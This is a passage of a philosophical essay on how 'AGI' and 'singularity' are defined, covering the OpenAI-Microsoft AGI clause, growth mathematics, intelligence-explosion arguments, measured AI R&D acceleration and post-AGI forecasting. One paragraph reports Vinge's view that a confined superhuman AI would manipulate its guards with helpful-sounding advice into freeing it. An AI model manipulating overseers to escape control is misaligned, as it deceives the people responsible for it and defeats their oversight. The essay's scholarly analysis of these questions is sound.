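In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) explain more precisely how speakers can benefit from an unclear word. Many ordinary words are polysemous: they have several related senses. This is usually innocent, but it becomes strategic when speakers gain from suggesting one sense while remaining free to fall back on another. LaCroix and colleagues call one form of this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". When researchers say that a language model "hallucinates", the public may imagine a mind that sees things. If anyone objects,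 the researchers can reply that the word is only a technical term for a kind of error. LaCroix and colleagues don't require an intention to deceive, because they think speakers are responsible for misunderstandings they could easily foresee. They list "general intelligence" as a further example.

LaCroix and colleagues distinguish such terms from empty signifiers, whose meaning has become so indeterminate that groups with different demands can unite behind them. A glosslighter needs a term with at least two meanings, one to suggest and one to retreat to. They also deny that "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms, or that it refers to nothing, as "the present King of France" does. They object to how people use such terms, and that objection would make little sense if the terms had no meanings to exploit.

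Brockman's remarks at the launch of Astra only partly fit this account. According to Siegler, he admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. A glosslighter who is challenged retreats to a narrow, technical definition. Brockman could have used the one in OpenAI's charter, but he fell back on his "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is looser still.

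### A contract that depended on AGI

Brockman could be relaxed about the term because, as he told the reporters, it no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had for nearly seven years. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins with Microsoft's July 2019 investment in OpenAI, which made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI publicly, but "most economically valuable work" is a poor basis for deciding when one company's rights end.

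The companies first defined AGI by a profit threshold. According to press reports from December 2024 quoted by Willison, they agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

Philosophers judge a precisification by how simple and useful it is and by how well it preserves the ordinary use of the word. A profit threshold is simple, but it doesn't match the ordinary use of "AGI" well. An excellent system for placing advertisements might earn $100 billion without being able to do anything else, while a machine that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold the same thing for less. The threshold also isn't completely exact, because people can disagree about whether a system is *able* to earn money it hasn't yet earned.

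In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Microsoft had agreed to have a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so that part of the deal did not depend on the term.

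Courts handle many vague standards in a similar way. A jury can decide whether a driver took reasonable care, although nobody can say exactly where reasonable care begins. A panel gives both sides a decision to act on, even though it doesn't make "AGI" any more exact. It also removes a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early.

The panel's role was short-lived. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. OpenAI said that the new agreement offered greater predictability. *Definitional alignment* points out that the companies have not said publicly that they found the trigger unworkable,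 so we can't be sure that the definition was the problem. But the dates and payment cap in the new agreement are much easier to apply. If the clause had still been in force when Astra launched four months later, Brockman might have put a lot of money at stake by saying that he thought AGI had arrived.

### Dropping, redefining or replacing the word

Toner wants people to stop using the term "AGI". She thinks they use it mainly to predict a sudden change in the world or to say that AI still has a long way to go. In the second case, she suggests saying so directly or using "superintelligence". She admits that this word is vague too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for it to be useful. If AI keeps improving, "superintelligence" will eventually lose its usefulness in the same way, and a commenter on her article already sees misleading definitions of it. Even if people dropped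 "AGI", we would still have to interpret years of forecasts, surveys and company documents that use it.

We could keep the term "AGI" if we defined it by its economic effects, as 4gravitons does in the comparison with word processors. On that account, it makes sense to talk about a single technology that makes it uneconomic to hire people for intellectual work, because the abilities needed for many intellectual tasks tend to come together. They do in people, but Astra's uneven results suggest that they are less closely linked in machines.

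The best argument for an economic definition, given in *Definitional alignment*, is that it measures something society cares about. *Definitional alignment* also objects that a machine may replace a worker because it is cheap rather than because it matches the worker's abilities. If cost is part of the definition, the same machine could become an AGI when electricity gets cheaper and stop being one when the price rises. Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking what machines could do, whether or not employers use them, and by fixing the list of jobs in advance. One common threshold is the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025. This definition is precise enough for a forecast about work. It is less suitable for predicting a broader transformation of the world because, as Toner reports, some people who have thought hard about the subject expect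 huge changes that may not show up clearly in economic statistics.

For predictions of a sudden change, Toner recommends naming the milestone that is supposed to cause it, such as fully automated AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also asks for specific goals. Milestones have borderline cases too, such as research that runs without people except that someone still signs off the budget once a month. But whoever names a milestone can also say why it matters, and the reason helps to settle such cases. If automated research matters because AI could then improve itself without waiting for people, a monthly signature that never delays anything makes no difference. People care about AGI for too many different reasons to settle its borderline cases this way.

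Another possibility is to keep the term "AGI" but replace its single threshold with several levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed DeepMind's levels partly as a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. With levels, two people can agree about how well a system performs and on how wide a range of tasks, even if they disagree about which level deserves the name "AGI".

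The best remedy for vagueness depends on the purpose. A contract needs a date, a number or a judge, and a forecast needs a stated list of tasks or a milestone. Someone who says only that a company is working towards AGI may not need a more exact definition. *Definitional alignment* accepts that people can coordinate around a common vocabulary even if it is too vague to settle claims.

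## Does "technological singularity" describe anything that could happen?

"AGI" is too loose a term for some contracts and forecasts, while "singularity" comes from mathematics and has an exact meaning that hardly anyone expects a technology to satisfy. In the sense relevant here, a growing quantity has a singularity if its formula goes to infinity at a finite date.

Fast growth alone doesn't produce one. Suppose that *x* measures some ability and starts at 1. If *x* grows in proportion to its own size (d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, where *k* is a constant), its growth is exponential. If it grows in proportion to the square of its size (d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²), its growth is hyperbolic. With *k* set at 0.1 and time in years, the two compare as follows:

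| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 100 | about 22,000 | no value |

The exponential doubles every 6.9 years, however large *x* has become, so it is finite at every date. The hyperbola doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within the first ten years.

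### Two routes to infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to estimates of the world's population between AD 1 and 1958:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. An exponent of exactly 1 would make this the same kind of curve as the hyperbola in the table, and 0.99 is very close. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, which the paper's title gave as Friday, 13 November 2026. In billions of people, the formula compares with the real figures like this:

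| Start of year | Formula | Actual (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades after the paper appeared, there were more people than the formula predicted. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the real number and implied that the population was growing by 14 per cent a year, when the true rate was about 1 per cent. For the day before it reached infinity, it gave a population of about 60 trillion. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the final date came. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, soon after von Foerster published, and then fell as people had smaller families.

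The other way growth could become infinite is through computers that design faster computers, which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered in 1985. Suppose that speed doubles every two years while the designers work at human pace. If computers take over the design work at that pace, the first doubling takes two years and makes them twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Speed would double infinitely many times in 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. This is hyperbolic growth again, because at each doubling, speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting level, where *t* is the number of years elapsed.

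Nobody expects the series to run to its end. For the thirty-first doubling, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about six hundredths of a second. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proves that a process of separate rounds of improvement reaches infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the ability grows without limit over those rounds. Shorter and shorter rounds don't guarantee that infinitely many will fit. If the rounds took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, the total would eventually exceed any number of years, so only finitely many rounds would fit in before any given date.

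If every round takes at least a month, the ability is finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by more than the last. Ord thinks some minimum time per round is likely. With a minimum of one month, Solomonoff's doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then a month each. Computers would be 32 times as fast after just under four years and about 130,000 times as fast a year later. Growth would be only exponential from the sixth doubling on, but it would still transform computing.

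### A trilemma

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument for giving up the concept of a technological singularity. The argument is a trilemma for people who believe that a singularity is likely soon and that we should prepare for it.

The critic argues that if people who predict a technological singularity use the word "singularity" literally, they are talking about a mathematical artefact, something that appears in theories but probably never in nature. The critic's examples include the infinite density that general relativity gives for the centre of a black hole and the infinite speed that a simple formula gives for water directly over a plughole. If these people use the word as a metaphor for a great upheaval, the critic says, their evidence fits other hypotheses equally well, and if they mean neither, they are talking nonsense.

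But water does spin faster near a plughole. The formula makes its speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, which is roughly right over much of the bath but wrong in the middle, where it gives an infinite speed. Similarly, a growth formula that reaches infinity in 2040 might describe the 2030s well. Ord isn't sure whether anyone who works on such models expects an actual infinity. They expect the model to fit for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of abilities, and then fail.

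In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of the word, in which rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses it in a sense between the two, to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The critic replies that Chalmers must either mean the word literally and admit that a singularity will never happen, or mean it metaphorically and defend the evidence. However, a definition that leaves out the infinity can still be literal. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers again defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence, through successive generations of machines, to far beyond the human level, and such an increase will either happen or not.

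The first part of the trilemma does apply to some people. Kurzweil insists that growth rates will stay finite, but he published a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" whose best-fitting curve, according to the critic, goes to infinity in 2029.

Some literal infinities are also harmless. Ord gives the example of the average number of tasks a machine does per mistake. For a machine that gets one task in a thousand wrong, this number is a thousand. If the machine stops making mistakes, the number becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99.9 to 100 per cent. Physicists call an infinity like this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears when they choose another.

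The second part of the trilemma concerns the argument that technological progress has long been accelerating and, if it continues to accelerate for a few more decades, will transform our bodies, minds and societies. The critic answers that the same data also fit a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. For example, an exponential that starts at 1 and grows 2.72-fold each year reaches 20.1 after three years, while a logistic curve with nearly the same early growth and a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 19.7. That difference would be hard to detect in real data. After ten years, the exponential reaches about 22,000 and the logistic curve about 957.

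This is a good objection to confident forecasts, but it assumes that the forecasts have a meaning. Data can leave the choice between two hypotheses open only if the hypotheses differ, and these two clearly differ in the tenth year. The critic also thinks that a law of logistic growth governs change in general, and that the forecasts are therefore probably false. The history of population gives this some support. But a false forecast still has a meaning, and knowing that growth will level off tells us little until we know where. Growth that levels off at a million times today's level might first bring about everything that believers in a singularity expect.

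A metaphor can also be exact. "Population explosion" is a metaphor, but demographers can say what it refers to and when it began to subside. The number of people rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time the growth rate was rising too. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) says that a similar account of the singularity needs a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will bring about a discontinuity in human history. He chooses the general intelligence of self-improving machines as the quantity and argues that it won't grow this way.

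The remaining charge is that the term is nonsense. According to the critic, anyone who accepts this must regard predictions of a singularity as unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscientific. Yet von Foerster's formula gave a dated prediction that was plainly wrong. The charge is also hard to combine with the other two, that a singularity probably never occurs in nature and that the data leave it open, because we can't judge either without some idea of what a singularity would be. The critic also allows that machines may come to exceed human intelligence without a singularity, and that we can plan for advanced AI without using the word.

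The critic has a better case against people who keep adding new meanings to the term. The economist Robin Hanson counts any overwhelming departure from previous trends as a singularity, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The critic compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he chose, and asks why Hanson doesn't just talk about departures from previous trends. That would be clearer, but Hanson's definition is intelligible, so the complaint is only about his choice of word.

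Ugar (2025), in *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, wants ethicists to drop the subject for another reason: it distracts them from bias and discrimination in existing systems. Ugar also argues that the technologies in question aren't feasible in the near future. Neither claim implies that the concept is incoherent.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

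An intelligence explosion is the most definite meaning of "singularity". Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that is better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines.

Chalmers explains why this makes a loop. If people designed the first such machine, then it is a machine people can design. Since it can improve on anything people can design, it can improve on itself. By similar reasoning, its successor can do the same.

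A series of ever-better machines doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good concluded would "unquestionably" happen. Machines with scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on improve forever without reaching 2. His argument needs a further premise about the size of the improvements.

Chalmers puts the argument in a more careful form. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

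1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise to allow for disasters, deliberate prevention and the possibility that nobody wants to build such machines. He restricts "defeater" to things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they already have. If the word covered anything that might prevent a singularity, the argument would be close to a tautology.

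The missing premise about size is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the seventy-third is more than a thousand times as intelligent as the original. Chalmers recognises that returns might diminish, so that an improvement of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case no generation would be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original. Both cases start with the same 10 per cent improvement, so we couldn't tell from the first round of self-improvement which one we were in.

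### Ten per cent more of what?

These calculations assume that one machine can be 10 per cent more intelligent than another. Percentages make sense only on a scale with a real zero. A 22-kilogram parcel is 10 per cent heavier than a 20-kilogram one, and it would still be 10 per cent heavier in pounds. But 22°C isn't 10 per cent hotter than 20°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 71.6 and 68 degrees, a difference of about 5 per cent. IQ has the same problem, because psychologists set the average at 100 by convention. An IQ of 110 measures how someone compares with other people, not how much intelligence they have.

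The comparison with a mouse requires only that we can compare the gap between mouse and human with the gap between human and machine. But if we can only rank minds, we can't compare those gaps either.

Ord illustrates the difficulty with chess ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade. Both descriptions are correct, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

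Unlike exponential growth, which becomes linear, a literal singularity is still a singularity after this change of scale. If the odds went to infinity by a certain date, the rating would too, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

Chalmers knows that his argument assumes a measure of intelligence, and he tries to show that it can do without one. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) explains, he needs only a self-amplifying capacity that correlates with other capacities we care about. The ability to design AI systems is an obvious candidate. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter calls this a clever way to avoid defining intelligence. He mostly agrees with it, but complains that it doesn't tell us what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like.

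The proposal helps with measurement, since particular capacities often have natural units. For example, one system might train a model to a given standard with exactly half the computing power that another needs. The remaining difficulty is whether different abilities would stay correlated. Today's models tend to be good at many things together, but that doesn't guarantee that other abilities will keep up when one improves a thousandfold. Ord describes how some abilities might fall behind. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. We could then have an explosion in programming and mathematics without one in, say, political judgement. Whether to call that an intelligence explosion would be partly a matter of choice, even if it were fairly clear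 what had happened.

### A scale with a top

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence quickly rises far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, in which it becomes infinite in finite time. Every score on the intelligence measure he devised with Legg lies between 0 and 1, so infinite intelligence on that scale is a contradiction, like a probability of 300 per cent. This is the clearest case of incoherence in the subject, but it arises only when someone combines a bounded measure with an infinite result.

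Some activities can only be done so well. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult can play perfectly, so no machine will ever play better. Chess also has a best possible strategy in theory, but finding it by searching every line of play would take more computing power than anyone could build. Programs can therefore get closer to perfect play without reaching it.

A change of scale can make steady progress look like an explosion. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily from 0 and reaches the maximum of 1 at a certain moment. If we record 1/(1 − *I*) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity at that moment, even though the program plays exactly as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.998.

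If intelligence has a maximum, it can't become infinite, but it could still explode in Hutter's weaker sense, depending on how far below the maximum people are. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly but are far from perfect at chess. Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum in general, though he can't exclude it. He adds that tiny differences near a maximum may have large effects, as in a race where a split second decides who gets the prize.

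Hutter also warns against mistaking speed for intelligence. If the owner of a computer running a simulated society doubles the speed of the whole simulation, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their surroundings speed up with them. People outside see the same decisions arrive sooner, and if the speed keeps increasing, they eventually can't follow what is going on. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

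The answer depends on what we measure. The outsiders could still record how many problems the society solved in a day, and that number would double whenever the speed did. This would be a speed explosion. An intelligence explosion in a stricter sense would require the society to solve problems that it could not have solved at the old speed, however long it had. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because someone who needs an answer within a week can't use a machine that would take a century to find it.

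### Would intelligence grow that fast?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept. He argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, and his five objections all concern growth.

Thorstad first argues that the hypothesis claims a great deal. Its defenders often imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Growth faster than this would have to continue for a long time, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single example, that Alan Turing was more intelligent than an average person and could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that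 this is one observation from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

The second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

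Some models of an intelligence explosion already allow for ideas getting harder to find. In one that Ord discusses, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and it grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and would be 1 if twice as many made twice as much progress. When the researchers are AI systems, greater efficiency also speeds up research, because more of them can run on the same computers. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the power is 1.3 and growth is faster than exponential. If β is 1 instead, the power is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. So Thorstad is right that ideas may run out too quickly for an intelligence explosion, but showing that they get harder to find isn't enough to establish this.

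His third objection is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. His fourth objection is that some technologies are already close to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

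The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites research finding that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But the gains in chess and Go were measured in Elo ratings, and Ord shows that the same gains are exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

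Here the dispute about growth becomes one about meaning. Thorstad says that anyone who claims a 33-million-fold increase in intelligence should explain what kind of intelligence has increased so much, and why more of it would give a machine extraordinary powers. He is right to ask, but his own claim that intelligence has grown slowly also needs a scale for measuring intelligence. The objections about ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits depend less on such a scale, because they apply to any ability that takes research to improve.

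### Measuring acceleration

Researchers can now study part of this question directly. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

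The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. The team tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could still see a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace.

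The claim "twice as fast" needs a less demanding scale than "10 per cent more intelligent". Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points one year and by 19 the next. If we double every score and add 50, the gains become 20 and 38, and the second is still 1.9 times the first. The claim therefore doesn't need a true zero, but it holds only if a point means the same amount of progress at the top of the index as at the bottom, and nobody can be certain of that.

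The result also bears on Thorstad's objections. Lorica says the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping. Models improve through better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour, and a simple model in which the two matter equally implies that Anthropic must be getting four to nine times as much work from its researchers. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests a factor of about ten, though she stresses how uncertain this is. On her account, ideas are getting harder to find at Anthropic,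 as Thorstad would expect, but progress has still sped up.

A year of faster progress is much shorter than the decades of growth that he doubts. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it doesn't, Anthropic's models may keep improving at twice the old pace, which would be a one-time change and not an explosion.

More data should help distinguish these possibilities. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast. The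 assessment of Anthropic uses the period from March 2024 as its baseline, so the company's recent progress was fast even compared with that faster period.

Acceleration alone wouldn't show that a literal singularity was coming. In Ord's example, an ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential, yet the ability would be finite at every date. The time between generations of models would be a better guide. If developers needed six months for one round of improvement, three for the next and six weeks for the one after, they would be following Solomonoff's series. If the time stopped falling at a month, they would no longer be following it, however much better each new model was.

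## Can anything definite be said about a world after AGI?

Someone could predict exactly when AI will transform the world and still have no idea what the world will be like afterwards. People who write about a "post-AGI" future promise abundance or warn of extinction. These descriptions may have no content, either because nobody can foresee what minds greater than ours would do, or because AGI has no definite date of arrival and so "post-AGI" doesn't refer to any particular time.

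### The wall across the future

Vinge first encountered the problem of foresight while writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would think of, an author would have to be as clever as the character. Vinge applied the same reasoning to history in his 1993 essay.

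If Vinge's wall hides everything, promises of abundance and warnings of extinction are both guesses, but they still have a meaning. "Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died" is true or false, though nobody will ever find out which. "No humans will be alive in 2100" is just as clear. So even the strongest version of Vinge's claim casts doubt on our evidence about the future, not on the concepts we use to describe it. It still matters how much the wall hides, because a warning with no evidence behind it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

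Vinge thought some things could be said about the world after a singularity. In his essay, he names human extinction as one possibility and suggests that superhuman minds might treat us as we treat animals. He also argues that confining such a mind would not work. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would eventually come up with helpful-sounding advice that led them to set it free.

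In 1998 Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea of the singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that thirteen people responded, Vinge replied, and a public debate followed on an email list. Several commentators objected to calling the world after the singularity "unknowable". One pointed out that if we could know nothing about that world, we would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. Another criticised the comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans, because people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and so can follow a general explanation of a mind unlike their own.

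In a post to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He found Vinge's more careful phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", hard to object to. He thought the real disagreement was about timing, since most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants' world in a billion years is hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson wasn't sure what Vinge was claiming about the speed of this change, and he asked others on the list how they read it. He took the claim to be that progress gets faster as the brains or computers behind it do. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become vastly faster over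 the past century without speeding progress up much. He was also unsure how to measure progress. Later in the debate, he conceded that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus the discussion.

In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge still placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and he brought up the goldfish again.

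### Predicting the win but not the moves

Whether something is predictable depends on what we ask about it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can't predict Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster but can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city may not be able to predict any of the turns but can still be confident of getting there.

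*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more exact with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and we have no idea which it will choose, so we give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue chooses its move at random with those same chances. Our forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, but we expect Deep Blue to beat nearly everyone and RandomBlue to lose to any competent player. A forecast of the result can therefore contain information that is missing from any forecast of the next move.

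These predictions depend on knowing the person's goal. We know that Kasparov is trying to win because that is the object of chess, and the visitor knows that the friend is heading for the airport. We have no similar way of knowing what superhuman machines would be trying to do. People who promise abundance assume that the machines, or whoever controls them, will want everyone to share in it. People who warn of extinction usually assume that the machines' aims will be incompatible with our survival. Both forecasts are definite once we add these assumptions, and we can look for evidence about them by studying how developers train machines and how the machines behave.

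A few predictions need less knowledge of goals. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding an alien machine of unknown purpose. If it had superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, because almost any purpose needs energy. We might expect superhuman machines to gather energy for the same reason, though we couldn't infer from this how much they would leave for anyone else. Competition makes prediction harder. When two equally strong programs play each other, we can't predict the moves or the winner, and a world with many rival AI systems could be more like that game than like Kasparov's.

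### When does "after" begin?

The phrase "post-AGI" could be ambiguous, because machines' abilities are so uneven that they could meet different definitions of AGI at widely separated times. If they met every definition within a few months, the ambiguity would hardly matter. Historians can write about "the post-war economy" without specifying whether they mean after May 1945, when the Second World War ended in Europe, or after that September, when it ended in Asia, because four months matter little in a history that covers decades.

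Take the sentence "After AGI, wages will fall". Let us say that it means that average wages, adjusted for inflation, will be lower ten years after AGI arrives than on the day it arrives. In the following imaginary history, wages start at 100 in 2028, rise to 130 by 2038, drop to 90 by 2044 and then recover slightly:

| What counts as AGI | Year reached | Wages that year | Wages ten years later | "After AGI, wages will fall" |
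|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks on a set of mental tests | 2028 | 100 | 130 | False |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work | 2034 | 120 | 90 | True |
| Ability to do every task people can do | 2044 | 90 | 95 | False |

Under the first threshold, the sentence is about what follows an exam result, which may have no immediate effect on anyone's job. Under the second, it is about an economy where people are still better than machines at some valuable work, and under the third, an economy where machines can do every task. Three forecasters, each using a different threshold, could agree about what will happen every year and still disagree about the sentence. In 2040, for example, two of them would say they were living in a post-AGI economy, and the third would say that AGI was four years away.

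### What economists stipulate

Economists who model a post-AGI economy avoid this confusion by first stating what AGI can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define it as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. Wages then depend on how fast automation takes tasks away from workers compared with how fast the accumulation of capital makes the remaining human work more valuable.

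If human tasks have no maximum complexity and enough of them are very complex, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a maximum and machines reach it, wages collapse. According to Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Korinek and Suh call the first case "business as usual" and the second "baseline AGI". The names are apt because, in the first case, there are always tasks machines can't do as long as they can handle only limited complexity at any given date. AGI in Korinek and Suh's sense therefore never arrives, however much machines improve.

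Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AGI makes it possible to do all valuable work with enough computing power alone. Each kind of work has its own date by which this becomes possible, so the model has no single day on which AGI arrives. His main results don't depend on such a day, because they describe the state the economy approaches after all these dates have passed.

Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts. The economy can't keep growing unless it does more bottleneck work or the price of that work soars, but it can grow without more supplementary work. He proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If all work is a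 bottleneck, total output approaches

Y = A × (Q + C)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, C is the computing power needed to replace all its workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power their work saves. Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each would take 10 units, and A is 1. When the economy has 1,000 units of computing power, output is 2,000 and workers receive half. When it has 99,000 units, output is 100,000 and workers receive 1 per cent. Each worker earns 10 in both cases.

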